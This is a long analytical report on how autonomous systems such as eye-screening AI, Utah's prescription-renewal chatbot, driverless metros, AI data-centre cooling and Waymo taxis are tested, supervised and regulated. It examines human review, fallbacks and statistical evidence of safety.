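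The evidence that autonomous screening reaches more people is stronger. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent. That addresses the main weakness of ordinary screening, patients not turning up. But a higher completion rate does not show that the results are accurate. The sensitivity figure comes from the original trial, which had no participants under 22, so it may not apply to teenagers.

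The same review describes a test of a rival system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the English national programme. EyeArt detected 95.7 per cent of the cases that needed referral. Consecutive patients are a better guide to routine use than a specially recruited sample. This result can't be fairly compared with IDx-DR's 87.2 per cent, because the two studies used different patients, definitions and reference standards.

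Developers may have to collect evidence again when they change the camera, even if the disease and the question stay the same. Digital Diagnostics has paired a later version of its software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and captures less of the retina, so the software receives less information. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a study of this version at eight primary care sites in 2023. The company funded the study, and the FDA advised on its design.

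Digital Diagnostics also accepts liability for the system by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". This largely removes one of the barriers in the 2020 workshop report, that nobody knew who would be liable for a machine's mistakes. A doctor who cannot check the reading has little reason to accept the blame for it, whereas the company can improve the software and spread the cost over all its customers. Such a promise is easier to make when the software has one task and a measured error rate.

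### Utah's prescription chatbot

Doctronic's task is much broader. The New York company already ran a free health chatbot when it proposed to Utah that its AI renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on 6 January and described it as the first in any US state to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

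State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend specific rules so that companies can try out AI under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's chatbot, which renews prescriptions. The state's licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice and relaxes some rules on remote medicine. It also promises not to discipline Doctronic's clinicians merely for being the named prescriber, so a doctor's name may eventually appear on a renewal that no doctor has reviewed.

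The agreement does not change federal law, privacy law or patients' right to sue, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. Utah cannot exempt Doctronic from FDA rules. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and it may still decide that Doctronic's chatbot needs authorisation.

A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle.
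2. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

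The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew prescriptions for controlled substances. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can too, because each renewal is labelled as coming from an AI system.

The original list has 192 entries and is more varied than the word "routine" suggests. It includes vitamin E, melatonin and paracetamol, common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and many contraceptives. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them. The state has since removed one drug. An excellent average result across the list could hide poor handling of one of the riskier drugs, just as Waymo's low crash rate hid its trouble with school buses.

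Passing difficult cases to a doctor resembles switching to the backup controller in an aircraft. The trigger is the weak point, because Doctronic's software has to recognise from a conversation that a case is complicated, whereas Auto GCAS calculates height and speed. A second language model reviews every conversation and may catch many errors, but it is also a learned component and can't detect a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

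### Removing the doctors in stages

Doctronic's plan gradually reduces the doctors' role but never removes it completely.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has issued the renewal |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

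In every phase, doctors continue to handle the cases that the software passes to them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase than the agreement does, with the company checking only 10 per cent of cases. The agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing, so the plan may have changed, or the article may be wrong. The difference matters because, under the agreement, phase two is the last phase in which anyone would check every renewal.

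If doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence, using the 3/r formula from the driverless-car calculations, only that the rate of such mistakes was below 1.2 per cent. After 1,250 renewals with no dangerous mistakes, the limit would be 0.24 per cent, or 24 in every 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for an allergy tablet but less acceptable for a blood thinner.

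Sampling in phase three is better at detecting a general decline than a rare danger. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 5 per cent sample has a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the ten, and a 10 per cent sample has a 35 per cent chance. The patients would also have received the drugs by the time doctors reviewed the sample. Doctors could make detection more likely by reviewing more of the renewals for riskier drugs, but the published plan doesn't require this.

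The plan also sets no minimum rate of agreement between doctors and the software for moving to the next phase, although it lists agreement among the things the company will measure. For Legion, another company in Utah's programme, doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of its decisions in the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

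### What the first results can show

In May, the state published results from the early months of phase one. TechTarget reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations to renew. For the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the request. The agreement rate rises to 97 per cent if approval by either doctor counts.

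That second figure is biased in the software's favour, because only the disputed cases appear to have gone to another doctor. The extra review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor. If both companies measure agreement in the same way, Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98 per cent standard on either figure.

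More reassuringly, most of the software's apparent errors were on the side of caution. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 87 patients seeing a doctor unnecessarily and about 22 renewals that neither doctor supported. The sample was small, however. If there were 250 requests, the software recommended about 180 renewals, and the long-run rate behind the 97 per cent could be anywhere between about 94 and 99 per cent.

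State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because software can't be expected to agree with every doctor when doctors disagree among themselves. But if doctors routinely differ over several cases in 100, the agreement rate won't reveal a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000, because the mistake will look like an honest difference of opinion.

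The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the software and the doctor could make the same mistake, and this would count as agreement. The two checks would then be no more independent than the Patriot sites that confirmed each other's false target in 2003. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, raised this risk at its May meeting. Doctors who see the software's recommendation first may also go along with it, as the Patriot crews did.

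The reviewers worked for Doctronic too. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. The state could learn more if its reviewers decided each case from the patient's full medical record before seeing the software's answer. Testers could also slip in invented patients with hidden dangers and count how many of those dangers the software and the doctors each catch.

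About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The company's own analyses rated disagreements between the software and doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Because doctors approved every renewal, the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the software and the doctors together. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

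### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board heard about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, spot a side effect or notice that the drug no longer helps. Patients who keep renewing without such a check could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

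The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board should have agreed its letter at a public meeting. The members present at a public meeting on 21 May unanimously ratified the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes (2026).

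Full review by doctors, the state's main argument, is a good reason to let phase one continue. But the board was chiefly worried about what comes later, and full review cannot justify phases two and three, whose purpose is to find out whether patients are safe without it. The pilot would have been easier to defend if the state had told the board which results would lead it to keep the doctors in place.

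The board may in turn overrate the care doctors ordinarily take with renewals. Doctronic says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than a busy practice, even if it is less perceptive than an attentive doctor. Nobody has measured which description fits most renewals in Utah, so neither side can show that the chatbot is better or worse than what patients would otherwise get.

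Access to medical records is a more concrete point of dispute. The patient's doctor may have a record of a failing kidney that the patient has forgotten or never understood. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered in May whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot, and weighed its advantages against how little information doctors often have when they renew a prescription. The state later listed better access to records among its improvements. Better access is probably more useful than further agreement statistics, because the software and its reviewers could use the records to find errors in the patient's account.

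The American College of Physicians (2026) joined in on 25 June, urging the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In early July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. About a month later, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had set up a working group with the board.

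### Utah in late 2026

Utah has since expanded its programme. On 5 October it presented three new pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The partners include two of the state's large hospital groups (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The pilots could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

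A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal. A patient asking for a renewal has already taken the drug, usually without serious harm, and a doctor has already made the diagnosis. For a first prescription, the software has to make or confirm the diagnosis. Utah allowed software to issue first prescriptions even though Doctronic was still in phase one, according to the last public reports. Acne is a fairly mild condition to start with, though some acne drugs can harm an unborn child.

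The state responded to some of the criticism by announcing outside evaluators along with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Its health advisory group includes clinicians and researchers from several universities, and it has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. Its ideas for permanent rules include clinical trials and a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor an AI system much as hospitals supervise new doctors.

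Doctronic's own legal position is less clear. Its 12-month agreement took effect on 24 October 2025, with an option to extend. That term has ended, apparently without any public announcement of an extension or a move to phase two.

### A trial beforehand or evidence in use

IDx-DR and Doctronic both act without a clinician, or are meant to, but the evidence for them differs at almost every point.

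| | IDx-DR | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify photographs for one disease | Interview patients and decide on about 190 drugs |
| Evidence before launch | A trial of the actual task | A company study of a different task |
| Source of the correct answer | An independent laboratory with better images | Company doctors using information from the chatbot |
| Pass mark | Set in advance | No figures in the published plan |
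| Software during the test | Frozen | Open to adjustment |
| Permission | Federal authorisation | Temporary state waiver |
| Liability | The maker accepts it by contract | Untested in court |

The earlier study behind Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. Their leading diagnoses matched in 81 per cent of cases and their treatment plans in 99.2 per cent. These results suggest that the system is capable, but diagnosing a sore throat is different from noticing that someone on a blood thinner has started taking another drug that makes bleeding more likely. The FDA would probably not have authorised IDx-DR based on its performance on a different disease. Company founders also co-wrote the Doctronic study.

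Some of the contrast comes from the tasks. IDx-DR receives four photographs and has three possible outputs, so a trial with 900 participants can test most of what it does. Doctronic's patients can write anything, in several languages, about many combinations of conditions and drugs. No trial could cover all of these, and real patients will raise problems that nobody would have thought to include. This is the circular problem from the 2020 workshop report, and a small launch in which doctors approve everything is a reasonable way to start addressing it.

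But a release can be staged without lowering the standard of evidence. Doctronic could have run its software silently alongside doctors' ordinary renewals before offering the service. The state could have set a pass mark, required the company to freeze the software during each phase, and begun with a dozen low-risk drugs. The chatbot's task is so broad that the evidence will stay incomplete, but none of these steps depends on a narrow task. The breadth therefore does not explain why the pilot started with so little evidence.

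Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Such a policy could give an injured patient some chance of compensation. But it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts had not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

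### Approving changes before they happen

After the first results, Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every case in which doctors found it too cautious, its approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent. It would be difficult to do this without also approving some cases that the system was right not to approve. After tuning, the results from the first patients would apply to an older version of the software.

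If a medical device needs FDA authorisation, a significant change to it normally requires a new application. With an approved predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

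A plan has three parts. The first describes each change the manufacturer expects to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

An eye-screening company might, for example, plan to retrain its network every year on new photographs from the same type of camera. It could promise to release a new version only if sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits on patients whose images were not used in training. Detecting glaucoma as well would give the device a new purpose, so it would need a new application.

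How much protection such a plan offers depends on the details of the test. Suppose a retrained version detects 82 per cent of cases on average, but must detect at least 85 per cent in a test on 198 diseased patients, the number in the IDx-DR trial. It has about a 13 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company trained five such versions and tested each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about 50 per cent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts, uses a larger test, or requires the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the threshold.

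These plans handle change after approval better than the arrangements for driverless cars in the United States, where companies can update the software without asking anyone first. They suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee and measure, so they are harder to apply to a chatbot. If its developer replaces the underlying language model, every answer may change slightly, and no short list of test results would capture all the effects. Doctronic has no such plan, since the FDA has not authorised its chatbot. Utah can amend the pilot's protocol in writing, but the agreement does not require the company to repeat phase one after changing the software.

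### Rating devices by their independence

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper proposes rating these devices partly by how independently they act. It is not guidance, companies do not have to follow it, and the agency may adopt a different approach or none.

The idea behind it is sound, because the same answer is riskier when nobody checks it. When a program drafts a renewal for a doctor to approve, a mistake can do harm only if the doctor misses it. That safeguard is gone when the program sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy. Doctronic would therefore move up such a scale between phases one and two even if its software stayed the same. A rating would have to apply to the software together with a particular arrangement for human review, and a company would need new evidence before removing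 the doctors.

Independence alone is not a sufficient basis for assessing medical AI. IDx-DR acts without a clinician but has a single task and a known error rate, while a chatbot that only advises can still mislead a patient about almost anything. A scale that counted any doctor's approval as full human control would also, like the Pentagon's definitions, fail to measure how much judgement the person exercised.

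## Infrastructure: driverless metros, data-centre cooling and power failures

Driverless metros have carried passengers since 1981, and their builders avoid most surprises by controlling what can get near the train. Few other machines run in such a closed-off space. Doctronic's chatbot has to handle whatever its patients type, a data centre's cooling plant has to cope with the weather and ageing equipment, and in December 2025 driverless taxis in San Francisco had to deal with a power failure that switched off the traffic lights.

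### Four grades of metro automation

The first fully driverless metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, according to BusinessDay. By the end of 2018 there were 64 such lines in 42 cities, totalling 1,026 kilometres, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). UITP expected the total to triple by 2023 if projects stayed on schedule, but by then it had reached only 1,686 kilometres, or 9 per cent of the length of all metro lines, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*.

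Rail engineers use four grades of automation, which the international standard IEC 62290-1 defines.

| Grade | Who runs the train |
|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, with equipment that brakes if the train goes too fast or too far |
| 2 | The train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track |
| 3 | No driver, but an attendant on board works the doors and can drive in an emergency |
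| 4 | Nobody on board |

In 2016, about 90 per cent of the Paris metro ran at grade 2, according to its operator, RATP (2016). Drivers at that grade do little driving, but they would notice a person on the rails. A grade 4 line needs another way to keep the track clear, so removing the driver can mean more work on the stations than on the trains.

### Why a closed track is easier to assure

In the metro system RATP describes, each train reports its position by radio to a computer that controls one zone of the line. To keep trains apart, the computer calculates and sends back a movement limit, a point that the train must not pass. Older lines divide the track into fixed sections and admit one train to each, whereas in the radio system the safe gap moves with the train.

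The train must always be able to stop before its limit. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a guaranteed braking rate a, it needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 80 kilometres per hour, with a two-second delay and braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is about 290 metres. The train has an easier task than a car, despite the car's much better brakes, because it does not need a camera to check whether those 290 metres are clear.

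The position reports cover only trains, so builders have to keep everything else off the track with tunnels, viaducts and fences. Many lines also have platform doors that open only when a train is in place. Vancouver's driverless trains run without platform doors, and sensors detect people who enter the track.

Restricting the environment changes part of what engineers have to prove. They have to show that a child cannot easily reach the rails, rather than that a train can recognise a child. They can do this with ordinary evidence, such as inspections of fences and tests of the circuit that prevents a train from leaving with its doors open.

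Fail-safe design covers most of the remaining faults. The emergency brakes need power or air pressure to stay off, so they come on if the supply fails. A train that loses radio contact for too long also stops. Stopping is usually safe because the train is on its own track and the zone computer holds other trains back. The main exception is a fire in a tunnel, where it is generally better to continue to the next station. Long delays between stations are also risky, because passengers may force the doors and walk along the track.

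IEC 62267 sets safety requirements for driverless urban trains, but only for trains with a track to themselves. Among the European railway standards, EN 50126 covers managing safety throughout a system's life, and EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling equipment. EN 50128 covers the software, and its successor, EN 50716, came out in 2023. These standards suit driverless metros because the traditional assumptions still hold: engineers can write nearly complete requirements, the surroundings have known limits, and the programs that keep trains apart follow explicit rules.

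### What the metro record shows

UITP, an association that promotes public transport, says automated metros carry millions of passengers a day "safely and reliably", but its statement does not include an accident rate. A fair comparison with ordinary metros would also be difficult because driverless lines tend to be newer and often have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver.

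Two of the best-known accidents illustrate the remaining risk. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept a command to reverse from reaching a train's motors. The train left the terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. The designers had overlooked this fault, which did not make the train stop. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a head-on collision on a driverless line injured more than 200 people. One of the trains was under manual control, so the automatic system was not enforcing that train's movement limit.

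Neither accident killed anyone, and such events have been rare over four decades of heavy use. This record is evidence that the whole system of fences, doors, signalling and staff is safe. It is weak evidence of how a driverless vehicle would perform without the fence, and cities cannot fence off their streets. Even a taxi company that restricts its cars to streets it has mapped cannot control who else uses them.

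### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and data centres use chillers, pumps and fans to remove it. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a program that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out. They liked the results but found the work too laborious, and asked whether the program could make the changes itself.

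*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls data-centre cooling autonomously. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software then picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits and sends it to the data centre. The paper lists eight safeguards.

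| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Confidence check | The AI discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence |
| Two-layer verification | The AI checks an action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own |
| Constant communication | The cloud software and the plant stay in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Software watches for any broken limit |
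| Automatic failover | If the AI breaks a limit, the plant goes to a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | The switch avoids sudden changes to the equipment |
| Conventional backup | Ordinary rules run the plant whenever AI control ends |
| Human override | Operators can take over at any time, and their commands outrank the AI's |

Like the run-time monitors used in aircraft, the local checks and the conventional backup do not depend on how the neural networks reach their decisions, but the confidence check relies on the networks themselves.

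The fallback also needs time to work. Suppose a cooling loop holds 10,000 litres of water and absorbs one megawatt of heat. If the chillers stopped, the water would warm by about 1.4°C a minute, or 7°C in the five minutes between the AI's decisions. At five megawatts, it would warm by 36°C in the same time. The AI therefore sets targets, such as a water temperature, and leaves second-by-second control to conventional equipment. This division becomes more important as AI servers produce more heat.

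Under AI control, the cooling system initially used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before. After nine months it used about 30 per cent less, even though the engineers had restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings. Both figures are relative to the system's earlier performance, so other changes at the sites may account for some of the gain.

### A fairer test, and what it revealed

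Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar system more carefully with the building-equipment company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional program, which engineers had tuned beforehand, controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The AI used 9 per cent less energy than the conventional program at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site.

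Their paper also explains how a confidence check can work. Several neural networks learn from the same data but start from different random values. Each predicts the result of a proposed action. If μ is their average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree and u is the limit, the system allows the action only when

μ + ασ ≤ u

where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay below 8°C, the average prediction is 7.5°C and α is 2. The action passes if σ is 0.2°C, because the cautious estimate is 7.9°C, but fails if σ is 0.4°C, because the estimate is then 8.3°C.

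Networks trained on the same data can agree with each other and still be wrong if that data covers too few actions. Luo and colleagues found that their model often ignored the proposed action. The old control program had made nearly the same choices every day, so the training data contained little information about the effects of other choices. The researchers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected.

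The limits were also hard to write, because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw it but had never had to list them all. They and the researchers ended up with 59 limits on the AI's actions, which it could always obey, and 24 on the results of those actions, which it could only predict. Some combinations left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional program broke them as well. Unclear requirements caused trouble even in a machine room with a single measurable goal.

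The researchers retrained the networks every day, with the conventional controls available as a backup. The sensors were a weaker point because their readings drifted. A limit on water temperature gives poor protection if the thermometer reads low, and a local check that uses the same thermometer will not detect the error.

### Learned cooling since 2018

Other companies have followed Google. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in a simulator rather than on a live site. In a pilot, it cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Gao went on to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control systems to data centres.

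Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre. Their controller broke no safety or operating limit in 2,000 hours of experiments. By the 3/r formula, that gives 95 per cent confidence that it would break a limit less than about once in 670 hours, or once every four weeks. This would be a poor guarantee for a system without a backup, but it is much more acceptable if the local controls catch most of the violations and the rest cause financial losses rather than deaths.

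The savings vary too much between sites for anyone to promise a figure. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that published savings are not always comparable. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research survey, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real use.

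Many data-centre operators still prefer AI to advise rather than control equipment. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 73 per cent of respondents would trust AI to analyse sensor data, but only 35 per cent would trust it to control equipment and 14 per cent to change configurations, according to GIXtools' *Data center survey*. Their caution is reasonable, because saving a few per cent on electricity may not be worth a small chance of shutting down a data centre.

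### The San Francisco power failure

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. It knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo programs its taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A taxi sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but sent requests faster than remote staff could answer them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Cars waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion.

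In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not continue without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. A taxi that got stuck at three junctions would count three times, so accounts that describe more than 1,500 stalled taxis may overstate the number. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

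At least three of the stopped Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

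Stopping is a much weaker fallback on a public street than on a metro line, even when it prevents a collision. A taxi that stops at a junction may block a fire engine, while a metro train that stops in a power cut blocks only its own line.

### Why the requests piled up

Remote workers can keep up with requests on every ordinary day and still be overwhelmed in an emergency. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute, and the cars normally send ten a minute, leaving half the workers' capacity free. If a blackout triples the requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one to join will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

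Ordinary variation would almost never cause this. If the cars asked for help independently, at an average of ten requests a minute, a minute would reach 30 requests only about once in seven or eight years, and half an hour of such minutes would practically never happen. But the cars run the same software and all met the same unusual situation during the blackout, so their requests were not independent. A company that planned its staffing around average demand would have treated a foreseeable event as almost impossible.

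Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several systems that were supposed to fail separately. A simple way to estimate its effect is to assume that a share β of all failures comes from a shared cause. If each of two pumps has a probability p of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + (1 − β)²p²

If p is one in 1,000 and the failures have no shared causes, both pumps fail about once in a million times. If only 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 20,000 times, or 50 times as often. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable that one too.

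The power failure in San Francisco interfered with the cars' driving and made it harder to help them. It flooded the remote staff with requests, disrupted mobile networks and congested the streets that recovery crews had to use. The police and firefighters who might have moved the cars were also busy with the blackout.

Phil Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The distinction is useful because a review of the driving software alone might have found little wrong, even though that software generated the requests.

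### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures, trained its hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests for confirmation would shorten the queue but also reduce human checks. Waymo said that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which gives some support to the change. By the 3/r formula, this rules out an incident rate above about one in 2,300 crossings, though some of those cars crossed with a remote worker's confirmation.

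At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. It also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" alerts, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

California had already passed a law in 2024 that addressed part of the problem. It required companies to provide, by 1 July 2026, a hotline on which emergency workers could reach a person within 30 seconds. The law gives regulators a clear limit to check, but a quick answer helps only if the person who answers can get the car moved.

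Days after that deadline, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards on how driverless cars should behave in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

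Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could combine a power cut with damaged roads, fires and a complete loss of mobile service. Regulators could collect evidence beforehand by requiring a drill in which software imitates a request from every car in the city at once, and measuring the longest wait. They could then repeat the drill with half the staff missing and the mobile network down.

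### What AI may do in industrial control rooms

A common-cause failure would do far more damage at a power grid, waterworks or nuclear power station than at a taxi company. These facilities already use a great deal of automation. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second without human approval. But such devices follow fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly, so an operator who accepts them need not accept a neural network.

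On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI with operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the two lead agencies. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), describes typical uses of AI at each level of an industrial site.

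| Level | Typical use of AI | Advice or control? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Supplying data to train models | Neither |
| Local controllers | Small trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state | Some direct control |
| Control room for one process | Early warning of equipment faults | Advice |
| Whole site | Predicting maintenance and recommending actions to operators | Advice |
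| Business network | Language models and agents that analyse data and improve office work | Mostly advice |

The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Where AI does control equipment, companies should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

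The agencies prefer systems that push data out of the industrial network without giving the AI permanent access back in. A one-way link physically limits the AI to giving advice. It can predict that a pump will fail, but neither the AI nor someone who hacks it can switch the pump off. Google's cooling system could not work this way because its cloud software has to send commands to the plant.

The guidance is voluntary, and the security agencies that published it do not license reactors or set reliability rules for power grids. WaterISAC shared it with water utilities the next day, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards concern office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

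Most binding rules assume a human operator. The mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid require certified people in its real-time control rooms, so a program that recommends switching a line normally advises someone with the authority to refuse. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI includes a scale of autonomy, from programs that assist human decisions to programs that act without human intervention. The scale helps the agency prepare for applications but does not approve any. One early use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant was to search technical documents at Diablo Canyon in California.

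Advice from an AI program can still cause harm. When faults are rare, even an accurate program can raise more false alarms than real ones, as in eye screening, and operators may start to ignore it. If the program is nearly always right, they may stop checking its advice and lose the skill to run the plant without it. The agencies recommend training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or what they can see and hear. This gives operators an independent reason to doubt the machine, which the Patriot crews lacked.

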